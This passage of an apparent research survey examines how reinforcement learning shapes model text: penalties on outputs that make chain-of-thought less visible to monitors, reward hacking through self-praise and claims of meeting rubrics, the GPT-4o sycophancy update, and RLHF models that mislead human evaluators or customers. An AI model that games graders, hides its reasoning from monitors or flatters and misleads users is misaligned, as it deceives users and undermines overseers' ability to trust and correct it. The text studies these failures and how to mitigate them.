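| Without it | 75% | 20% | 0.55 | +0.175 | −0.025 |

Ordinary training discourages the expression in the reasoning, even though the expression helps with the task and the reasoning isn't graded. With reward targeting, training slightly encourages it instead.

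Reward targeting still leaves the reasoning and the answer sharing weights. Mind and Face, an idea of the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model, the "mind", to write the reasoning and another, the "face", to read it and write the answer. The penalty's gradient through the answer then changes only the face's weights. But the mind's tokens are still trained on the total reward, including the penalty, so their advantages in the example would remain −0.175 and +0.175. Each remedy therefore addresses a problem that the other leaves, and Drori and colleagues also tested them together.

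Mind and Face with reward targeting differs from Mind and Face alone only in the term r_pen ∇log π(z | x), so any difference in their reasoning comes from applying the answer's penalty to the reasoning tokens. In MONA's coding task, by contrast, one model wrote both steps.

Both remedies have drawbacks. Using two models takes more memory, and the face has to process the whole text before it can continue. This should at most double the computation needed to generate text. In one of the team's early experiments, which had not been optimized for speed, training took 30 percent longer. Reward targeting adds almost no computation, but it requires a reward that comes in separate parts. If a reward model returns one score for correctness, tone and everything else, there is no separate penalty to leave out. The modified update also no longer follows the gradient of the total reward, so training may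 end with a lower total reward.

### Factoring a derivative without expanding it

In the clearest experiment, Qwen-14B has to factor the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8. Take (x − 1)²(x + 2)², an invented case of the lowest degree. One method multiplies everything out, differentiates to get 4x³ + 6x² − 6x − 4, and then looks for factors. The other uses the product rule, which gives

2(x − 1)(x + 2)² + 2(x − 1)²(x + 2) = 2(x − 1)(x + 2)(2x + 1)

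and never needs the expanded derivative. The prompt contained worked examples of the product rule, but before training the model did not use it.

Drori and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalized any output that contained the fully expanded derivative, which a simple text search can detect. They ran the same search on the chain of thought, but only for measurement, not for training. They trained models with no penalty, with the penalty alone, with the penalty and each remedy separately, and with the penalty and both remedies, and averaged the results over ten runs.

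With the penalty and no remedy, the model earned a high reward, but the expanded derivative vanished from its reasoning. With both remedies, the reward was still close to its maximum of 1, and the expanded derivative appeared in about 26 percent of the chains of thought, most of the way back to its frequency without any penalty. The model could therefore avoid the penalty without changing its reasoning so much. Ordinary training changed the reasoning anyway because at least one of the two products in the gradient pushed in that direction.

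A reader of the paper remarked that Mind and Face alone hardly changed the result, and that the expanded derivative was still rare in the reasoning. The team did not dispute this. Because Mind and Face uses separate models for the reasoning and the answer, the penalty can affect the reasoning only through the credit that reasoning tokens receive for the answer. If the remark is right, that credit was enough by itself to make the expanded derivative rare. The result would not show whether shared weights could have done the same.

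The reader's main point was that the unwanted behavior in this task is writing the expanded derivative, so when the text search finds nothing, the behavior has not occurred and there is nothing to conceal. Drori and colleagues agreed. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they clarified that the experiment is a case of training on the output greatly changing the reasoning, not a case of obfuscation. They also acknowledged that the word "obfuscate" in the title may mislead readers. This concession is serious for monitoring, but it matters less for the question of what early tokens are optimized to do, since the experiment still shows a penalty on later text changing earlier text that the grader did not read.

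### Two tasks with a shortcut

The other two environments do allow concealment, because the model can succeed reliably only by taking a shortcut. In one, Qwen3-8B solves puzzles in a computer terminal. Penalizing mentions of the shortcut in its output also reduced mentions of it in the reasoning, although the model kept using it. In the other, Qwen3-4B answers questions that come with a hint, and penalizing mentions of the hint in the output had the same effect.

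In the terminal task, the two remedies together raised the monitor's detection rate on the reasoning without lowering the reward. When the penalty depended on a fixed phrase, detection rose from about zero to about 85 percent. When it depended on a language model judge, detection rose from 6 to 21 percent, slightly above the 17 percent without a penalty, and the reward rose from 0.45 to 0.53.

In the task with hints, the combination restored detection to roughly the level seen without a penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero. Each remedy alone reduced the reward less but also protected the reasoning less. The training reward is the sum of the task reward and the penalty, so it does not show how much of the drop came from wrong answers and how much from outputs that still incurred the penalty. Drori and colleagues describe the drop as a loss of performance. Either way, separating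 the reasoning from the penalty can lower the reward. The face has to write an acceptable answer after reasoning that was not trained to make this easy.

### How far small tasks can be trusted

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised several caveats about the July 2025 note, which used an earlier version of the terminal task. He said that the shortcut took little or no reasoning, and that the model trained on a single task and could learn tricks specific to it. The team had also altered the task so that only the shortcut ever earned the task reward, and had designed the penalty to cause obfuscation. Shah described that penalty as close to grading the process, because the judge read the model's explanation of each step with the command removed.

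Shah also didn't find the size of the effect alarming. The judge's score for the reasoning, which is higher when the reasoning discusses the shortcut more, fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, while the share of solved tasks fell from 93.8 to 82.6 percent. Shah suggested that rewards that cause obfuscation might lower performance too much to be competitive, or that the penalty might actually have reduced the bad behavior. The second explanation can account for only part of the result, because there was no honest way to solve the task and the model still solved more than four fifths of the problems.

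Luke Marks, who co-wrote the note, accepted the caveats but replied that these runs had lasted only 10,000 episodes. In a single run of 40,000, the judge's score for the reasoning fell to 0.05 and the model solved 87 percent of the tasks. Longer training there strengthened the effect and recovered some of the performance. Shah had also asked how hard the team had to search for a setting that produced spillover, since a long search would have been reassuring. Marks answered that the penalties on words worked at the first attempt, but the team needed a few tries at the judge's prompt before the penalty on the output gave sensible results.

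The paper partly addresses this by covering three environments and larger models, and by including a polynomial task that can be solved without misconduct. But each model trained on one narrow task, and all were still small. Korbak expected spillover to weaken as models grow and receive more reasoning training. A model that treats its reasoning and its answer as different kinds of text should carry less over from one to the other. This argument applies mainly to parametric spillover. A large model's answer still depends on the reasoning before it, so the penalty can still assign credit or blame to that reasoning.

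The task also limits this effect. Earlier studies found that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor when they need to write it out to solve the problem. Drori and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, in which the text that disappeared was text the model didn't need. The gradient suggests an explanation. If leaving out a step makes a correct answer much less likely, the lost task reward outweighs the avoided penalty. In the invented example, omitting the expression lowered accuracy by only 5 points and avoided 40 points of penalties. Had it lowered accuracy by 60 points, ordinary training would have kept the expression.

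### Grading only the answer at larger scale

Hiding the reasoning from the grader is an established practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in the last stage of the model's training, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning, while a separate safety reward model scored the whole response. Both kinds of spillover remain possible, because the reasoning tokens still share the response's advantage and the same weights produce the reasoning and the summary. How much spillover changed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is a separate question, and preference rewards were used for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

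OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides the best evidence that spillover may be small in practice. It uses 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behavior. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitoring became somewhat easier early in training and did not become materially harder afterwards. OpenAI cautions that these are only two data points, and that even if no grader reads the reasoning, indirect pressure could still make it less informative.

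A stable average can also miss a narrow change, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out about a related problem. OpenAI had discovered that graders sometimes saw the reasoning by mistake, in 1.5 percent of the affected training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and reported in May 2026 that its monitorability score had stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, but noted that the score could stay the same even if training had removed something the model mentioned only rarely. It also thought that spillover from training on outputs could plausibly matter more than those few accidents. Drori and colleagues measured the property they penalized, which is a much more sensitive test than a general score but also much easier to fail.

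An outcome reward can also change the reasoning too little. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models of 20 to 120 billion parameters with rewards that favored outputs contrary to the intended task, and trained control models with the correct reward. The grader again saw only the output. The outputs followed the flawed reward, but the reasoning mostly still discussed the task as stated, and a monitor that read it flagged only 18 percent of the offending responses. The experiment was not designed to separate conditional from parametric spillover, but the result fits the conditional term, which puts pressure on reasoning only as far as the reasoning changes the expected reward. If the model can produce the rewarded output after an ordinary discussion of the task, the reward does not push that discussion to become more accurate.

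## Opening praise and self-justification in chat models

In ordinary chat training, unlike in the experiments that hid the reasoning, the grader can reward the opening of a response for its wording. This could encourage a model to compliment the user's question before answering it and to assure the user that the answer is good. In 2025, Moonshot AI wrote rules against both habits into the training of its model Kimi K2.

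### How Kimi K2 graded its own responses

Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes two kinds of reward. Automatic checks scored mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable results. Kimi K2 judged its own responses to creative writing tasks and open-ended questions, which have no such check. Moonshot AI first fine-tuned the model on preference data so that it could act as a critic. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the critic compared them in pairs against rubrics (written criteria for a good response). Some rubrics expressed general values such as clarity and natural conversation, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. A short "prescriptive" set was meant to prevent reward hacking.

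Each response ended up with one reward, r. Training then minimized the average of

(r − r̄ − τ log[π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)])²

where r̄ is the mean reward of the responses to that prompt, π_old is the policy that wrote them, and τ controls how strongly the update resists moving away from π_old. At the start of an update π equals π_old, so the logarithm is zero, and the update pushes the log-probability of every token in the response in proportion to r − r̄. As in GRPO, an opening compliment gets the same weight as the answer it introduces.

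During training, Moonshot AI also kept updating the critic with responses to tasks that have checkable results, to tie its more subjective judgments to objective ones. But checking an answer gives no information about compliments, so these updates probably do little to correct a critic that overrates them. A written rule can address the problem directly.

### Two rules and a side effect

The first prescriptive rule forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" The second forbids sentences or clauses that explain why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request, though the model may still describe what the response contains. One of the general rubrics already discouraged flattery anywhere in a response, so the separate rule about openings suggests that Moonshot AI expected flattery to be a particular problem there.

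A rule against a behavior is still weaker evidence than a measured rate. Moonshot AI may have seen compliments spread during training, or it may have known the habit from other models and added the rule as a precaution. The appendix listing the rules doesn't report how often either behavior occurred, with or without the rules. Even a high frequency would not show whether the reward produced the compliments or the model learned them earlier from example responses. For instruction-following tasks, Moonshot AI added another check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. It describes this, too, as something that models "might" do.

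If training did favor opening compliments, it most likely did so through a direct effect, in which the critic ranks a response higher for sounding friendly, whatever comes next. Self-justification is harder to classify because the critic might reward its confident tone, which would be a direct effect, or treat it as evidence about the rest of the response, which would be framing. The rules don't help distinguish these effects because they penalize the forbidden text in both cases. They also may not remove the incentive completely, because the critic can weigh a rubric against its own prior preferences unless Moonshot AI makes that rubric mandatory.

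Moonshot AI acknowledges that its rubrics may favor confident responses even to ambiguous or subjective questions, and that Kimi K2 may therefore occasionally overstate its certainty, but it gives no measured rate. It explains that the rubrics reward a direct, decisive answer when the user wants a recommendation or an explanation, and that the prescriptive rules discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong". Neither rule mentions disclaimers, but the critic may apply the ban on self-assessment broadly, since a sentence that doubts the response also comments on it. The overstatement would again be a direct effect, because the hedge would lose reward for its own wording.

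### Paying a model to praise itself

To study such habits under controlled conditions, researchers need a grader with a known flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions. One judge scored each response against a rubric. A second judge checked only for a chosen feature, and the reward rose by 0.5 when the feature was present. In two of the eight runs the feature was explicit self-praise, so including it raised the total reward as long as it lowered the first judge's score by less than 0.5.

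The table covers the six runs in which the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds of finding the feature in responses that did the task well, divided by the odds in the other responses. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in responses that did the task well.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
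|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Self-praise took the longest to spread, although Qwen3-4B produced it 95 percent of the time when prompted to. The researchers suggest that a feature already present in good responses spreads along with them. This early spread would be incidental reinforcement, and the direct effect of the bonus would become dominant later. Rarity may also explain part of the delay, and the researchers suspect it is why exploitation never began in two of the runs.

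Once the policy had learned to praise itself, it got worse at the tasks. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without any bonus and 31.7 before training. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics, it scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without any bonus and 42.8 before training.

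The bonus makes this a direct effect by design, since the second judge ignores the quality of the response. But the first judge also read the self-praise, and its scores levelled off or fell after exploitation began. If the praise made that judge more lenient, the effect was too small to offset the decline in response quality. Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, gives a faint hint of leniency. The self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5 there, and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences their policies had learned to exploit. But among models trained on health questions, the self-praising one scored lower, with 8.5 against 10.6.

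Nobody would add such a bonus on purpose, so its relevance depends on whether ordinary judges have a similar bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues cite six papers that reported length bias, self-praise, flattering tone and similar failures in ordinary training. One is *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group. Other developers have therefore met the problems that Kimi K2's two rules address, although Wang, Hao and colleagues cite the six papers as a group and don't say which system had which failure or how often.

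### Claims in place of content

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, used reinforcement learning to train models to answer science questions. A judge, Qwen3-32B, set the rewards by checking each response against a rubric. Before this training, one model had learned to imitate complete responses from a larger model that could see the rubric. Another had written its own responses and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a phrase search flagged 75.2 percent of the first model's responses and 1.7 percent of the second's for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

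One prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The first model described a derivation without giving one, stated that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks and gave the second model, which wrote out formulas, 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge regraded only the flagged responses, so the first model's flagged responses lost about 0.57 each on average. Part of that loss might have occurred because the instruction made the judge harsher in general. The second model is a poor control for this because the judge regraded so few of its responses.

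Of the findings on chat models here, this one looks most like a framing effect. The rubric requires certain content, and the judge marks it as present because the response claims to contain it. The effect is framing if the claim makes the judge read a sketchy derivation more generously, and direct if the judge accepts the claim as a substitute for the derivation. A swap test with both strong and weak derivations would help separate the two. The search also covered whole responses, so the 75.2 percent includes any claims made at the end, which cannot affect the earlier text.

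The habit may well have started before reinforcement learning. The larger model that wrote the responses for imitation was told to maximize its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and some of its responses may have contained such claims. Reinforcement learning could then have amplified the claims that fooled the judge. When the researchers left out the instruction to maximize the score in a separate run, the policy instead learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content. The earlier training seems to have determined which exploit the policy found.

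At least one policy trained against a judging model has collapsed into writing little more than short, generic openers, which leaves almost no later text for the opener to frame or steer.

### Checklists that ignore order

Judges give misplaced credit for many things besides self-praise. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's progress comes from such credit. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upward. Of the errors, 34.6 percent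 consisted of treating something absent or unstated as if the response had supplied it. A confident claim of completeness could plausibly invite that kind of error, but the study did not test such claims separately.

Better judging does not help if the rubric leaves out what matters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarizes results from Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the base model's on 78.4 percent. Criteria for whether a response contains something made up 90.2 percent of the total rubric weight. A policy can meet some of the safety criteria by adding a stock disclaimer, which earns reward directly, though at the end of the response rather than the start.

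This kind of rubric can also give the policy no incentive to put the important part of a response at the beginning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical answer in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. The paper reports that training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised the model's score on such criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

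The reward was a weighted sum of separate criteria, so a response could make up for missing or burying the key advice by adding easier items. To measure this incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and scored them again. Naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42 percent did not restore the lost quality. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counted only if the response met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the lost quality.

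The added items earn reward directly. None of the four effects is needed to explain why the emergency advice comes late, which is expected when a reward barely depends on where content appears in the response. An outcome reward can distort the opening sentence, but it can also leave it unshaped.

### A reward model and the word "Okay"

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write a counselor's next reply to a client. The reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. Over 200 training steps, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and averaged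 3.39 over the last quarter of training.

In a second run, another language model examined a sample of replies every five steps, looked for tricks that the reward model seemed to overvalue, and wrote penalties for them. A judge subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applied. The instructions for finding tricks list "formulaic openers and closers" as typical examples, so that phrase reflects what the researchers expected. The penalties are better evidence, and several concern how replies begin. These cover casual filler such as "Nice." or "Okay, so", three or more sentences restating the client's words before a question, and self-protective disclaimers before an observation. "Okay" spread in this run too, until a penalty covering it took effect. MindEval averaged 3.84 over the same part of training.

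The simplest explanation for "Okay" is a direct effect, in which the reward model gives the word itself a higher score. Steering is also plausible. One published reply begins "Okay — so here's what I'm hearing" and then restates the client's week at length. That opening almost requires a summary, and the reward model also appeared to favor long restatements. In the mathematics experiments with Olmo, the same word improved the solutions that followed. A swap test that adds "Okay" to replies written without it would help separate the two explanations. The penalty doesn't show which is right, because it would suppress the word in either case.

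In another example, a client mentioned having ice cream with his wife, and the model trained without penalties opened its reply with praise: "That is a really lovely image — I love how you framed it." The researchers chose this example for comparison, so it does not show how common such praise was.

One finding from their creative-writing task is easier to classify. The prompts came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and the share of reasoning texts that named the forum rose from 1 to 59 percent. The reward model did not score the reasoning, so the increase can't be a direct or framing effect. The remaining explanations are steering, chance, or spillover through the weights that the reasoning and the story share.

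Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counseling reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred one avoided all the known tricks. They then trained a new policy against the repaired model. The policy's reward again rose while its MindEval score eventually fell, and most of the tricks it used were new. Kimi K2's rules have the same limitation, since they cover only two behaviors and a policy may find others.

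### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model's flattery and its tendency to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift.

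A small change in the balance of rewards can be enough. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank response 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering one 0.3 ahead. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering response wins when

0.3w > 0.2(1 − w)

which means when w exceeds 0.4. At a weight of 0.35 training discourages flattery, and at 0.45 it encourages it, although neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not publish its weights.

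OpenAI released the model after its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could share the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, and none of the tests it used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy.

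OpenAI's account contains no figures on openers, so the four effects are hard to separate. A compliment in the first sentence could earn a thumbs-up directly, put the user in a better mood for the rest of the response, or lead the model to keep agreeing. Validating doubts and urging impulsive actions are features of the advice itself, so opening praise alone is unlikely to have earned the approval.

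OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that users enjoy at first but later distrust. But rewarding a response for satisfaction that comes much later could also teach a model to change what its users want, a danger that Uesato and colleagues warned of.

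## Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Graders can usually find flattery if they look for it, but a convincing argument for a wrong answer is harder to catch because they have to work out the right answer first. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to write such arguments. People approved the models' responses more often after training, although the responses were hardly more accurate. A later re-examination found faults in the training code that change what this result means.

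### Judging an answer in three minutes

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about texts of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy, built on Llama-2-7B, picked one and generated an argument for it. In the second task, a policy built on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, which has about 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

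Both policies learned from examples before PPO training, which used one reward per response. For the questions, Wen and colleagues compared two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers with arguments, and the general one on users' comparisons of responses from two models on the site Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The correlation between this reward and people's judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments.

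Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, using 250 questions or problems for each comparison. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether a response came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct judgments. They rated their confidence that each response was correct, and only a rating above 50 percent counted as approval.

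### More approval, mostly for wrong answers

The table shows what changed with RLHF. The first two columns of numbers are in percentage points. The last column covers only questions or problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Correct responses | Approved responses | Mistaken verdicts (%) | Wrong responses approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | −1.8 | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
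| Questions, task-specific reward model | little change | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | little change | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin flip.

The first row also reveals where the new approvals went. A mistaken verdict either approves a wrong response or rejects a correct one. The change in approved wrong responses is therefore half of the change in approvals plus the change in mistaken verdicts minus the change in correct responses:

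(9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3

So 9.3 of the 9.4 additional points of approval went to wrong answers. The same calculation gives a similar result for the programs if their accuracy barely changed.

The evaluators' mistakes do not seem to come from carelessness. Depending on the setting, between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's responses. Evaluators used the full three minutes for answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

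As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions or problems. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than under the original reward. In the question task, this reward did not depend on the argument, so training did not make the arguments more convincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests that the persuasion came from what the original reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

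The evaluators' comments suggest what persuaded them. Before training, the model already invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant, and one argument switched from defending answer A to defending answer B. After training, the model kept to one answer and supported it with better-chosen quotations or more plausible made-up evidence. In one case it invented economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

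The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the APPS tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but the evaluator found the error in its clearly organized code.

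### A story cut to 482 tokens

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally wanted to build on this work. Using the published code, they reproduced the training result for questions with the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5 percent of cases before any reinforcement learning.

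Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the length of the stories. The code cut each one off after 482 tokens, although Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o's answer was no for about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. It was a reasonable judge of this, since it chose the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time when given the full story.

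The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's response, but not the story, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples that left out the stories. The evaluators in the human study did have the story, so the reward models graded responses with less information than the people they were supposed to imitate.

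These faults explain why choosing the right letter earned almost no more reward than choosing a wrong one. Apart from any hints in the question and options, neither the policy nor the reward model could tell which letter was right, so a policy could settle on B without losing reward. Training could still increase the reward by changing the argument.

In the original run, accuracy on questions with two options went from about 52 to about 50 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the policy had almost no accuracy to lose, and it had very little opportunity to gain any. Its failure to improve is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF does to a model that can read the text.

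The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected about a third of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, though, so the cuts probably explain less of the result here than in the question task.

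### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues fixed the question task with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required switching to Llama-3.1-8B because it accepts much longer texts. They also changed the prompts to make the policy give its argument before its answer and to tell the reward model not to trust quotations that did not match the story word for word.

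With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49 to 72 percent.

Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but again gave the policy a shortened story and the reward model none. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which reward rises and accuracy falls, did not return. Either the new model or the new prompts must have removed it, and the researchers did not test which.

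They take this as a sign that the original result is fragile, which seems right. The ablation result also contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. If the missing text were enough to cause the pattern, it should have reappeared in the ablation.

Their measure of reward hacking was also narrow. A policy can stay near chance while its arguments become more misleading. Wen and colleagues had found something close to this, with accuracy falling by less than two points as the arguments became more misleading. Only a test with human readers would show whether the arguments in the ablation still misled people.

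Chandna and colleagues had a small budget, and each run with the full stories took eight large GPUs about three days. They did not repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward model, or retrain on the programming task. The original false-approval figures therefore still hold for the particular models that Wen and colleagues trained, but the re-examination undermines the claim that a standard RLHF procedure produced those models.

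The original authors replied that the flawed graders were part of the design. They still considered the misleading behavior unintended because they had not prompted or fine-tuned the policy to deceive, or explicitly rewarded deception, though they accepted that intention is a matter of degree. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They added that popular training software often truncates long inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

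Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had help that this reward model lacked, such as a tool for verifying quotations. The reply is strongest on graders, because many real graders judge claims they have no time to check. It is weaker on the policy, because a grader's lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question.

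### When the grader cannot check the facts

Both sides accept that a grader who cannot check facts can reward a model for sounding right. A small invented model shows how much depends on checking. Suppose the policy's answer is correct with probability p, and its argument sounds convincing with probability s. The grader catches a wrong answer with probability k and otherwise approves any argument that sounds convincing. The probability of approval is then

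s × (1 − k(1 − p))

With k = 0, this is s, and accuracy adds nothing to the reward. The table starts from p = 0.5 and s = 0.6 and compares two possible improvements.

| Chance of catching a wrong answer | Approval at the start | After raising accuracy to 0.7 | After raising convincingness to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.456 | 0.48 |

Better checking increases the reward for accuracy, but a convincing style still earns reward. Even a grader who catches every wrong answer approves more of the correct ones if they sound more convincing.

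Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a simulated shop designed so that the user cannot check the assistant's claims. The assistant helps the user choose between three products. The user sees only the prices, while the assistant also has data on their features, sometimes incomplete. RLHF trained the assistant for the user's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant, based on Llama-3-8B, told the user that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

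| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

After training, more than 80 percent of responses received the highest satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had mainly stopped reporting what it believed. It did not seem to have become confused about the products.

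The training also affected what users bought. Before RLHF, a response that misled with literally true statements was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the study's measure of the quality of the user's decision. After RLHF, the drop was 0.89. These figures come from a regression, so other features of the misleading responses might explain part of the drop. The effect of training was much smaller outside the shop. Four kinds of misleading language, as labeled by a language model, increased by between 27 and 58 percent in the shop, but by only 8 to 10 percent on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios.

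This is better evidence that RLHF can reward false claims than the question task is, because here the assistant often had the information it needed and contradicted it. It is still weak evidence of how ordinary chat training balances satisfaction against accuracy. Immediate user approval was also only one of several reward signals in the GPT-4o update.

### Training for persuasion itself

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) deliberately trained one language model to move another towards a claim. The reward depends on the second model's final position, not on whether the claim is true, so k is zero by construction. Reinforcement learning made a model with only 3 billion parameters significantly more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other types of receiving model. All the receivers were models, and the 45 human participants only judged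 whether a receiver had changed its position in a reasonable way.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions and give their opinions before and after each one. The researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy texts, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, and finally trained it with identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments.

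| Text that participants read | Mean change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| After training on conspiracy texts | 0.103 |
| After further training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| After IPO as well | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

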